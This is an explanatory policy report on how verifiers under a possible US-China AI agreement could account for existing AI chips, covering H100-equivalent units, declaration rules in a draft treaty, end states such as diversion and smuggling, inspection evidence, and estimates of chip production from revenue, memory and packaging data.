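# Accounting for AI chips made before an international AI agreement: sold, diverted, smuggled, scrapped or lost

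## What an agreement would ask about chips that already exist

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running artificial intelligence models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. AI developers use large fleets of them for research, for training and for running finished models for customers, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. Governments that agreed to limit AI development would have to find the chips their companies had already bought before they could deal with them. A verifier (another government, or an international body) would need an account of the stock on the cut-off date, the day the agreement took effect.

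### Chips and H100-equivalents

Training a frontier model takes far more arithmetic than one chip can do in any useful time. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of roughly 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) for training the most powerful systems of 2024. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At half that rate, one H100 would need about 640 years for a run of that size, while ten thousand sharing the work at the same efficiency would finish in a little over three weeks.

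That dependence on thousands of expensive, specialized machines makes chips practical to regulate. But chips differ a good deal in speed, so the number of chips in a fleet is a poor measure of its computing power. Analysts therefore convert fleets into H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit of computing power equal to one H100. Epoch AI estimates that 147,645 of Nvidia's older A100 chips from the first quarter of 2022 equal about 46,554 H100e, or a bit under a third of an H100 each. It equates about 800,000 newer chips, the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026, with 2 million H100e, or about 2.5 H100s each. Inspectors therefore can't treat the H100e figure in a declaration as the number of chips to look for.

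A verifier needs both units. Limits on computing power make sense in H100e, while serial numbers, customs entries and thefts all concern physical chips.

The H100-equivalent (H100e) has more than one definition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets it at 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database uses peak 8-bit operations. An H100 runs 8-bit work about twice as fast as 16-bit work, so a chip that runs both at the same speed counts for about half as much in Epoch AI's figures as it would under the draft agreement. Negotiators would have to pick one definition before comparing totals. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock above 15 million H100e in January 2026, by the 8-bit measure.

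### Agreements that would need the count

The most obvious agreement would forbid training runs that use more than a set number of operations. Inspectors would enforce the limit by monitoring chips, so a cluster missing from their list could run a forbidden job unobserved. Other agreements might restrict data centers directly. Wasil and colleagues consider rules on the form, size, quantity and location of large computing facilities. These rules would also have little effect if some facilities were unknown.

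*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, starting from the principle that any capacity large enough to break the rules must be under control. Seven of the proposals include a registry of chip locations. Only the draft by Scher and colleagues would also gather the chips into monitored facilities. In the scheme Koopmanschap and Barten describe, holders bring most existing chips under control by declaring them when the agreement begins, and the verifier has to detect the rest.

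Parties could also agree to destroy some of their chips. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set a precedent by listing by name the warships that its signatories had to scrap. The idea remains undeveloped for chips, and Scher and colleagues mention destroying all existing stockpiles only as the alternative to central monitoring. An agreement to destroy a fixed share would depend especially on an accurate count. If a country holds 5 million chips, declares 4 million and destroys half of the declared ones, it keeps 3 million, or 60 percent of its true stock, even though all its certificates of destruction are genuine.

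No agreement of these kinds is in force, and nothing the United States and China have announced comes close to one. The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached by then. Official talks lapsed for two years, until Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume them (Xiao, Tsinghua University, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

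The talks have since moved in other directions, and none of the announcements described here includes an inventory of existing chips. At a September summit in Washington, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article set out the November agenda: shared practices for testing advanced models before release, and human judgment in command. After the leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military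 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips that same week, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### The declaration rules in the most detailed draft

The closest thing to a working text is a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team. The institute wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The United States and China would form the first Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement does not exist and describe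 many of the draft's numbers as best guesses.

The duty to declare applies to any "covered chip cluster", which the draft defines as a set of AI chips with more computing power, or more memory, than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if their machines exchange data at more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if their owner has networked them to work on one job. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify.

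The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s can complete a training run of 10²² FLOP in about a week, according to the paper's estimate. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take a hundred times as long, or roughly two years, so a small unmonitored set would be of little use for breaking the main prohibition. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

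Each party has 120 days after the agreement takes effect to locate and inventory its covered clusters and consolidate them in facilities it has declared to the technical body. A large data center could become a declared facility without moving its chips. Smaller clusters might have to move, because the draft forbids parties to spread chips over more sites than inspectors can monitor, and it suggests that a verification team should be able to reach any cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. Parties may not break up a cluster to get below the threshold.

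By the same 120-day deadline each party must submit a register. For every covered cluster it gives:

- the location
- the type and quantity of the chips
- serial numbers or other unique identifiers, "where available"
- the interconnects, meaning the equipment that links the chips together

The party then updates the register at least every 90 days. It must announce any planned transfer 14 days ahead and wait for approval. Broken or out-of-service chips remain registered as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction.

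Article V requires the register to list serial numbers only "where available", and without them an inspector could count chips but hardly match them with the maker's sales records. The register and the consolidation fall due on the same day, so the article does not guarantee a list of where the chips were before anyone moved them. The technical body can require chain-of-custody records for the transfers and send inspectors to watch, but the value of these measures would depend largely on how often it used them.

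The register is also limited to the clusters that a party has now, so it omits chips that the party's companies resold, scrapped or lost before the cut-off date. It also omits small lawful holdings. An owner with 15 H100s, for example, may keep them outside the declared facilities, provided nobody combines them with others or uses them for prohibited training. Even with perfect compliance, the registers would therefore list fewer chips than were ever made.

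### Whether old chips matter

Tracking down existing chips would be slow and intrusive, and some plans for AI agreements leave them out. The argument for doing so is that older chips soon make up a small share of total computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 each year since 2022. At that rate, the chips that exist on any given day make up less than a third of the world's capacity a year later and less than a tenth after two years. A verifier with limited staff might do better to monitor the few firms that make advanced chips than to search for old ones.

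Scher and colleagues raise this objection and reject it. They argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's stock. If a hidden cluster is big enough to train a forbidden model, it is still big enough after the monitored stock grows tenfold.

The growth argument also depends on continued growth. Koopmanschap and Barten list caps on chip production among the measures in the draft, and under a strict cap the old chips would stop shrinking as a share of the total. They could also become more useful. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year. If research kept up that pace, a hidden cluster could effectively do nine times as much after two years with the same chips. The draft restricts research partly for this reason.

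How much a hidden stock of chips matters depends on what the parties fear. If two countries keep developing AI under shared limits and worry mainly that a cheater will pull ahead, the hidden stock matters only relative to what everyone else runs openly, and growth does dilute it. Scher and colleagues fear instead that one dangerous system built by anyone, anywhere, would be a catastrophe, and dilution offers no protection against that. Their reply is sound for the agreement they propose and weaker for a looser one. It also leaves open how many chips would escape an account and how large a training run those chips could finish. Without those numbers, a verifier cannot use the principle to decide how hard to look.

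Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the parties track every new chip from the factory onward, nobody can add to the hidden stock later. The verifier would then have to search for old chips only once, when the agreement begins.

### Why neither side could rely on the other's declaration

The party that draws up a declaration stands to gain from leaving things off it. Even if inspectors visit every declared building and match every serial number, they will learn nothing about buildings that the declaration omits. Wasil and colleagues therefore define verification methods on the assumption that one party is actively trying to hide data centers or training runs.

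Suspicion would do damage even if both countries' lists were true. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and they warn that this could undermine the whole agreement. An honest government cannot clear itself by declaration alone, because a true register looks exactly like a careful false one.

A government could also sign an inaccurate declaration in good faith. Private companies hold most of the chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude from public data that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Smuggled chips are even harder to account for. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) notes that advanced chips have reached China through third countries despite US export controls. The people who hold these chips have reason to hide them from both Beijing and Washington. A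 Chinese register that included them would also show the United States where its enforcement had failed, so China would have little incentive to make the register complete without some promise of leniency.

Inspectors have to know where a chip is before they can check it, and technology does not yet remove that need. In principle a chip could report its own location and use remotely, but Scher and colleagues judge these methods immature, and an owner who wanted to stay hidden could decline to install the firmware this requires.

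The verifier needs at least one figure that the declaring party did not supply, and the natural choice is the number of chips that left the factories. If makers' records show 6 million chips going to buyers in a country that declares 5 million, the difference does not by itself prove the declaration false, since some of those chips may have been resold abroad, scrapped or kept in small lawful sets. But the other side can then ask what happened to the remaining million.

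## Assigning each chip to one end state

Suppose the declaring country reports that its companies scrapped 400,000 of the missing million chips, resold 400,000 and lost 300,000 to thieves, smugglers and fires. Those figures add up to 1.1 million, possibly because some chips were counted twice. If dealers bought 100,000 of the resold chips and later scrapped them, those chips would appear in both the resold and scrapped totals, even if the sellers and scrapyards each counted correctly.

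To test an answer like this, the two sides need categories with exact meanings and a rule for choosing between them. Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who check that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, already work this way. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists codes for the ways a site's stock can grow or shrink, such as export, discard or accidental loss. Common terms for what happens to chips, such as "sold" or "smuggled", can also serve as categories once the two sides agree on what they mean.

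### Six end states

A chip's end state is the last condition and holder that anyone can establish for it at the cut-off date. Six states cover nearly every chip that has left a factory:

- Declared sale: the maker or seller recorded a sale to a named buyer, who still holds the chip as stated.
- Diversion: the chip has moved away from the buyer, place or use declared at its sale.
- Smuggling: a diverted chip has crossed a border in breach of export or import law.
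- Decommissioning: the owner has taken the chip out of service, whether or not it still works.
- Recycling: someone has broken down retired hardware for materials or parts, some of which may work again.
- Loss: the holder reports that the chip failed, disappeared, or fell victim to theft or an accident.

Declared sales have to include chips that makers keep, with the maker counted as the buyer. Google installs many of its TPUs in its own data centers, and any maker may have unsold chips in stock. When an owner resells a chip and records the new owner, the chip remains a declared sale under the new owner's name.

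Diversion is a bookkeeping term here, and it covers some legal conduct. A company that sells its old servers to another local firm may have no duty to tell anyone, but the chips are no longer where the original seller's records place them. A chip can also be diverted without leaving its rack. *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, counts a change of end use or end user within a country as a transfer. The verifier can record a diversion without knowing where the chip went. The IAEA's definition of diversion includes removing nuclear material "for purposes unknown", and an empty rack that the owner can't explain would likewise justify recording the missing chips as diverted.

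Most decommissioned chips are out of use but could soon be used again. The IAEA calls a nuclear site in that state "shut-down". It calls a site "decommissioned" only if its essential equipment is gone or inoperable, so that nobody can use nuclear material there again.

A chip that fails in service could count as either a loss or a decommissioning. If the owner still has it, decommissioning is the better entry, because an inspector can examine the chip. Loss entries should also record the cause. The IAEA uses one code for both accidental loss and theft, but the difference matters for chips because a fire may destroy a chip, while a stolen one probably still works. Deliberate destruction, such as shredding, goes under recycling.

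### One chip, one state

The six states overlap. Smuggling is a kind of diversion, and a smuggled chip can later wear out and be scrapped. To prevent double counting, each chip is counted only in the latest state that evidence supports at the cut-off date. The diversion total therefore excludes chips that were later smuggled, and the smuggling total excludes chips that were later scrapped.

For example, a data center might buy an H100 in 2023, a dealer might smuggle it into another country in 2024, and its new owner might send it to a recycler in 2026. If the recycler's list of shredded items includes the chip's serial number, the chip's entry at the end of 2026 is "recycled". If the recycler recorded only two tonnes of servers, nothing links this chip to the scrap, and the entry stays "smuggled". Either way, the earlier events remain in the chip's file, where prosecutors can still use them,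 but they do not add to the count.

If there is no evidence of where a chip went next, it stays assigned to its last documented holder. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, recommends a similar principle for advanced chips. A paper trail would identify who is responsible for each chip, and the latest holder in the chain would be answerable if somebody diverted it. Every company would then have a reason to document the next transfer. The draft by Scher and colleagues relies on a similar presumption in its rule that keeps broken chips on the register. The presumption is harsh for hardware sold before any duty to document transfers existed, because an owner that threw out both the servers and their paperwork in good faith will appear to still have the servers.

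The rule also separates counts of events from counts of chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that export filings add up shipments over the years and do not describe what a site holds now. Smuggling estimates likewise add up border crossings. A verifier who subtracted every chip ever smuggled and then every chip ever scrapped would subtract some chips twice and get too small a remainder.

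Chips can be counted, so correct records should balance exactly. The IAEA expects small discrepancies at plants that process nuclear material in bulk, where measurement is imprecise. For countable items, it expects none and treats any discrepancy as a problem to investigate.

### Traced, inspected or unrecorded

An end state describes what happened to a chip, and a separate verdict describes how well the verifier knows what happened. A chip is traced if documents link it to a holder but the verifier has not seen it. It is inspected if the verifier has physically counted and identified it, or watched its destruction. Otherwise, it is unrecorded.

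A trace may identify a chip's owner but not the building where the chip is kept. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI attributed about 78 percent of the world's frontier AI chips to an owner but identified the facilities for only 15 percent, in a search that covered large sites. Avellar and Grunewald describe how an auditor could test traces by picking chips at random and following each one through the export license, invoice, air waybill and warehouse receipt to its final building. They rate the method's effectiveness as low because sellers can forge documents or hide behind layers of companies, so it would work mainly against evaders of low to moderate sophistication. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls rely on someone being able to check the user and the use after a sale, but provide no way to do so.

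*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an inspection procedure that starts with the serial number. The verifier asks for a particular chip and either sends an inspector to it or has it brought to a neutral site. Moving it is practical because the chips usually sit in servers that technicians can easily remove. The inspector then checks that the serial numbers match. Manufacturers often burn the number into the chip, where inspectors can read it electronically or by eye.

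The electronic reading matters because labels are easy to move. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that men linked to the server maker Super Micro had shown inspectors dummy servers with genuine-looking labels in place of machines already in China. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment runs. A powered-on chip can provide stronger proof by answering a cryptographic challenge using a secret key built into it.

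Inspectors would rarely identify every chip in a hall of 10,000, but they could count all the machines and check a random sample of chips. If 10 percent of the chips were fakes, a sample of 50 would have about a 0.5 percent chance of missing them all. If 1 percent were fakes, that chance would rise to about 60 percent, and inspectors would need to check around 300 chips for a 95 percent chance of finding one. Belfield thinks random audits would probably be enough to catch diversion, since a data center for frontier training needs so many chips. An inventory has to be more precise, because owners who hid 1 percent of a national stock of 5 million would keep back 50,000 chips. If chips are recorded as "inspected" on the basis of a sample, the record should include the margin of error.

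Some evidence is stronger than paperwork but weaker than inspection. A chip can send a signed reply to a server at a known location, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometers. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method highly but warn that evaders can manipulate the delays. They also discuss live video tours, which a forger might fake with AI. Under the definitions above, both kinds of evidence support a trace, but neither counts as an inspection.

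Their proposal for random return requests meets the definition. The verifier names a serial number, and the owner has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby embassy or government office, where staff examine it. Physical checks are hard to avoid for the existing stock as a whole. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) judged that secure tracking mechanisms on the chips were at least two years away.

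An unrecorded chip may be in the server room of a small company that nobody has asked, rather than deliberately hidden. A hidden chip can also look properly traced. Scher and colleagues estimate that 100,000 to 1 million H100s were smuggled into China. Many of those chips probably still appear in sales files as ordinary sales to a front company, so a verifier who relied on paper would wrongly mark them as traced declared sales. Verifiers can't use a smuggling estimate to assign a particular chip to an end state, but they can use it as a warning about how far to trust the traces.

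For each end state, the table gives the strongest conclusion a verifier could reach and how that conclusion could still be wrong.

| End state | Evidence it normally leaves | Best verdict available | What would make that verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared sale | Invoice, shipping papers, delivery receipt, inventory log | Inspected | Dummy servers, swapped serial numbers, or chips borrowed from another site for the visit |
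| Diversion | A mismatch between the sales file and the actual holder, or an empty rack | Inspected if someone finds the chip; otherwise often unrecorded | A copied serial number on a different chip, or a lawful resale that the verifier has overlooked |
| Smuggling | Seizure report, court file, customs mismatch, the holder's own admission | Inspected after a seizure or admission; otherwise often unrecorded | A valid export license that investigators missed, or a copied serial number |
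| Decommissioning | Maintenance log, asset register, storage receipt | Inspected in storage | The owner returns the chip to service after the visit, or shows a dead chip in place of a working one |
| Recycling | Recycler's certificate, list of serial numbers, weight ticket | Inspected if the verifier watched the destruction; otherwise traced | Someone removed the processors before the boards reached the shredder |
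| Loss | Failure log, insurance claim, police or fire report | Inspected if identifiable wreckage survives; traced for a documented accident; unrecorded for an unsolved theft | A false report, or a "failed" chip that somebody repaired |

Several of these tricks have nuclear counterparts. The IAEA's examples of concealment include overstating shipments and discards, borrowing material from another facility for an inspection, and replacing missing fuel assemblies with dummies.

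### Which end states are final

The inventory is much harder to finish because only verified destruction ensures that a chip never returns to use. A buyer can resell a chip, an owner can restart a retired one, and a technician can sometimes repair a broken one. Because of the risk of repair, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips to certify their destruction and that investigators watch the chip repair trade.

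Even a low failure rate can supply that trade. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing center, where technicians replaced about 0.45 percent a year. One center is weak evidence for the whole industry, but at that rate a national fleet of a million chips would produce 4,500 rejects a year. If repairers restored a tenth of them, they would have 450 working chips a year, far above the draft agreement's threshold of 16 H100s.

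Whether a chip's state counts as "terminal" therefore depends on the evidence. If one chip is shredded in front of an inspector and another is shredded by its owner in private, both are equally useless, but the verifier can stop tracking only the first. The IAEA makes this kind of judgment when it ends safeguards on nuclear material that has become "practicably irrecoverable". It keeps safeguards on material that is only temporarily unrecoverable and remains in storage. A verifier should likewise keep tracking a broken chip that is still in storage.

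No procedure will rule out every deception. Ansari argues that governance hardware should be designed to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, because making it impossible is too high a standard. For retired chips, that would favor measures such as numbered seals on storage crates, which an owner could not break without leaving a sign.

### Hard cases

Chips stored in a warehouse until a data center gets power are recorded as declared sales to their buyer. They count in full toward the stock because nobody has decommissioned them. A location check over the network can't reach them while they are switched off, so an inspector would have to open the crates. BIS treats a data center's failure to confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space as a warning sign of diversion. A long wait is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't by itself change how the chips are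 recorded.

If the cut-off date arrives while a chip is on a cargo plane, the sending country may already have removed it from its list and the receiving country may not yet have added it. The simplest solution is for the sender to keep listing the chip until the receiver confirms arrival. Nuclear exports are handled similarly, with IAEA safeguards in the sending state ending once the recipient state has assumed responsibility. The IAEA also matches shipments with receipts and reports the results to governments twice a year. For a chip in transit, the air waybill supports classifying it as "traced". *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests video surveillance in transit to detect tampering with chips, and the same footage could help show whether a crate left the planned route.

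Lawfully exported chips can also become hard to trace. A US rule of January 2026 would allow the sale of about 890,000 H200s, a successor to the H100, to customers in China, according to *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). IAPS concludes that it would be nearly impossible to verify who used the chips after the sale, since their holders could redirect them without the exporter's knowledge. Without evidence of diversion, such a chip remains a declared sale, traced to the importer as of the date on the last document. An invoice from 2026 will be weak evidence of where the chip is in 2029. Some foreign data centers that BIS has approved in advance must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, which keeps the trace current.

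When a Chinese company rents chips in a Malaysian data center, the chips are recorded as a declared sale to the data center's owner and counted in Malaysia's stock. Adding them to China's stock as well would count them twice, although an agreement might separately limit what foreign customers can run. BIS advises exporters to ask cloud providers to attest that they do not provide chips for training AI models on behalf of companies headquartered in China. If a provider gave that assurance and broke it, the chips would count as diverted from their declared use, even though an inspector could still find them in the same racks.

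Suppose a freight company near a port has 500 chips listed in the sales file as being in an inland data center. Even if the police are certain that the chips are about to leave the country, the chips are recorded as "diverted" and counted in that country's stock until they illegally cross the border. If officers seize and identify the chips, the verdict changes to "inspected" but the end state remains "diverted."

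When a holder comes forward with smuggled chips, the chips' entry stays at smuggling. The declaration is new evidence about where the chips are, but it does not change how they got there, and no recorded sale leads to this holder. Once the verifier has seen the chips, the verdict rises to inspected and they no longer count as unaccounted for, like any other inspected chips. The parties could offer the holder an amnesty without changing the entry.

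The verifier's account should track each processor rather than its board, because the processor does the computing. If an empty board turns up in a scrapyard, someone has taken the hardware apart and the verifier can record the board as recycled, but the processor remains unaccounted for until someone finds it. It may be running on a new board with a new serial sticker, in which case an inventory based on stickers would count it twice. The draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit the salvage or resale of components from retired chips unless the technical body authorized it.

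In the last case, a defense ministry lawfully buys 20,000 chips for a secret site. If it bought them in its own name, they are a declared sale, and they count as traced because the seller has records of them, even if no foreign inspector enters the site. If it bought them through a company that claimed the chips as its own, they are recorded as diverted because they left the declared buyer, even though the ministry broke no domestic law. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified programs will have obtained their chips through traceable channels at some point. Their draft does not exempt secret sites, but it would allow more automated monitoring and less foreign access at sensitive ones.

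Under nuclear agreements, the IAEA can suspend its checks on material that a state uses for a permitted military purpose, such as submarine propulsion. The state has to inform the agency and agree with it on the period or circumstances in which the checks will not apply. Under a similar clause for chips, the state would tell the verifier how many chips a secret site holds without letting it see inside.

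### Who knows where a chip is

The ministry in that example knows where its 20,000 chips are, even if every foreign government lists them as unrecorded. A verdict reflects what one party knows at one time, so each entry should list the party that reached the verdict and the date.

The information needed to assign each chip to an end state is scattered among governments, data center operators and chipmakers. Avellar and Grunewald note that US export filings are open to BIS, the Census Bureau and customs officers but not to the public. A Chinese data center operator may have a complete list of serial numbers for chips that those agencies have lost track of. Nvidia has been developing software that estimates a chip's location from its communication delays with Nvidia's servers, so Nvidia could know more about some customers' chips than either the US or Chinese government. *Toward a Global Regime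 for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes a central registry of each chip's owner, transfers, location and declared purpose. Registration would begin at the factory, so the records of older chips would have to be pieced together from whoever has them.

Pooling those records could reduce the number of unaccounted-for chips before any site inspections. If the US government cannot locate 200,000 chips and the Chinese government knows where 150,000 of them are, an American verifier would count 200,000 as unaccounted for, while a body with access to both countries' records would count at most 50,000.

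## Establishing how many chips were made

To find how many chips are unaccounted for, the verifier starts with the number made and subtracts those it has inspected, reliably traced or proved destroyed. Any error in the production count therefore causes an equal error in the result. If makers produced 20 million chips and the verifier counts only 19 million, a million chips could sit in undeclared buildings while the account appears to balance. If the verifier counts too many, inspectors would demand that an honest government hand over chips that never existed.

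Makers know their own output, but few publish it, so outside researchers estimate it from company accounts and then check whether the factories could have supplied that many chips.

### From revenue to chips

The method works best for Nvidia, which reports its revenue in some detail every quarter. Epoch AI starts with what Nvidia calls data center "compute" revenue, which excludes most networking equipment. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, this was $102.3 billion. A little of it came from software and cloud services, so Epoch AI counts 95 to 99 percent as hardware revenue. It then splits the hardware revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors about each product, and divides each model's revenue by its average price to get the number of chips.

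For the quarter that ended on January 26, 2025, for example, Nvidia reported $11 billion in revenue from Blackwell, the generation after the H100, or about a third of its data center sales. Epoch AI estimates the price at $33,000 to $42,000 a chip. Dividing the revenue by those prices gives about 262,000 to 333,000 chips, and a middle price of $37,000 gives just under 300,000.

Nvidia's quarter ran from late October into January 2025, so some of those chips belong to 2025. After adjusting for the calendar, Epoch AI estimates 201,198 Blackwell chips for the last three months of 2024, with a 90 percent interval from 171,886 to 234,850. The estimate is not precise to the last few digits, but Epoch AI keeps them because adding up unrounded figures is slightly more accurate.

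Price is a weak point in the method. Large customers negotiate discounts, and some buy complete servers from Nvidia, so part of what they pay is for other components. Prices are even harder to estimate for Google, which designs its own TPUs and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI has to estimate Google's share of Broadcom's revenue, then build up a price from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's likely profit margin. It estimates about $12,000 for the seventh-generation TPU, while one research firm put the price at $8,000. At the lower price, the same revenue would imply 50 percent more chips.

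One good test of the revenue method comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells through October 2025, excluding China. (Huang spoke of 6 million Blackwells, but he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each one separately.) The revenue method had given estimates of 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The combined estimate was only about 2 percent too low, partly because the two errors offset each other. Measured in H100e, it was about 7 percent too low, because the undercounted Blackwells are each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

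Epoch AI first estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, which Amazon designs. It had no revenue breakdown, so it relied mainly on the size of two data center sites. In an early version of its data table, Epoch described its researchers as "relatively confident" that the total exceeded 2 million. Amazon then announced in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million. Verifiers should be wary of confidence intervals, because they account only for the errors that the estimators considered.

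### The total so far

By the end of 2025, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, about half of them made by Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026. Epoch AI estimated that the chips' combined computing power was also about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The two figures match only because millions of chips slower than an H100 offset millions of faster ones. An earlier estimate of 15 million H100e, from January 2026, used Nvidia accounts that ended in October 2025.

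An agreement signed now would have to account for a much larger stock of chips than one signed before 2025. Sales in 2025 alone added more than 10 million H100 equivalents (H100e), and Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held through 2026, sales that year would add about 25 million H100e and bring the total to around 45 million. This is a rough projection, and a verifier would need actual figures up to the cut-off date.

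The database also leaves some chips out. It covers Nvidia from 2022, Google from late 2022 and most other designers only from 2024. It omits gaming chips, which some AI developers use, and smaller lines such as Meta's in-house chips, of which Meta has deployed "hundreds of thousands". Epoch AI thinks the untracked AI chips provide less than 10 percent of the world's computing power. They could make up a larger share of the number of chips, since many are slow. The database doesn't subtract retired chips, which suits a verifier who wants to know how many were ever made.

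Sales revenue also leaves out chips that have been made but not sold. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of stock in April 2025, when the United States blocked exports of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China. Epoch AI divided that amount by the cost of producing each chip and estimated that the stock contained 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, which matches independent reports. Nvidia also had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of that year, according to Reuters. Neither batch had appeared in sales revenue, even though the chips worked. The verifier therefore has to add makers' unsold stock to their sales.

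### Checking the sales figures against the factories

A maker that understated its sales would still have needed three inputs for its advanced AI chips that are hard to get: processor dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. The verifier can estimate output separately from each. A die is a rectangle of silicon cut from a round wafer. HBM comes in stacks that sit beside the die, and advanced packaging joins the two, mostly by a process called CoWoS that belongs to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

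For processors, the calculation in Epoch AI's components model can be turned around to read:

chips = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield

Yield is the share of dies or packaged chips that pass testing. At advanced factories, die yields typically run from 50 to 85 percent, while mature forms of CoWoS packaging succeed 95 to 99 percent of the time. If a wafer holds 60 large dies and 97 percent of packages work, it produces 29 finished chips at a die yield of 50 percent and 49 at 85 percent. Without the factory's test records, someone who knew the exact number of wafers could still be far off on the number of chips.

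Those records would also need checking, because a factory could hide good chips by reporting them as scrap. A factory that processed 100,000 such wafers could divert 60,000 good dies by understating its yield by one percentage point. Inspectors could watch the destruction of rejected dies, or keep samples and retest them. The hidden dies would still need memory and packaging, though, and when a package fails, its die and memory are normally scrapped with it, so a cheat would have to falsify the die, memory and packaging records consistently.

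High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging such as CoWoS provide a better check on the number of AI chips made than wafers do, because few other products use them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced processor wafers. Most of the other wafers go to phones and computers. A few hundred thousand extra AI chips would therefore be hard to detect from wafer production, but noticeable at a packaging plant running near full capacity.

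So far, the public version of this test mostly shows that the sales figures are possible. Epoch AI calculates how many parts its own sales estimates would require and compares the results with estimates of supply, so the two sets of figures are only partly independent. It estimates that Nvidia's packaging used 187,000 wafers in 2024, close to JP Morgan's estimate of 192,000. It estimates that Google's used 81,000 in 2025, compared with 80,000 from one research firm and 96,000 from JP Morgan, whose figure may include Broadcom's work for other customers.

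The revised packaging model assigns about 87 percent of 2025 CoWoS capacity to the four designers. The remaining 13 percent is about as much as Google used that year for all its TPUs, of which it received more than 2 million. This remainder includes idle machines and other designers' products, as well as errors in the estimates, since TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity. It is therefore not proof of secret production, but an outsider using only public data on packaging could not rule out roughly 2 million hidden chips.

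The memory check has already detected stockpiling by Chinese companies. In the last quarter of 2024, the four American designers accounted for only 64 percent of HBM supply by value, leaving about $2.65 billion unexplained. Chinese companies were buying memory ahead of US export controls that took effect at the end of December. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped them about 7 million stacks in December, worth perhaps $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion at Epoch AI's prices. In the next quarter, the unexplained amount fell to about $940 million.

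These comparisons are more reliable for annual totals than for quarterly ones, because a processor wafer is finished roughly ten weeks before the chip is sold and packaging begins about eight weeks before. Some chips will also be half-made on the cut-off date. Nvidia's accounts for January 2026 list $8.8 billion of unfinished goods, valued at production cost, and Epoch AI assumes most of the AI chips among them had already reached packaging. The verifier would have to count unfinished chips separately and follow them to completion. Otherwise, a maker could finish them after the deadline and leave them off both lists.

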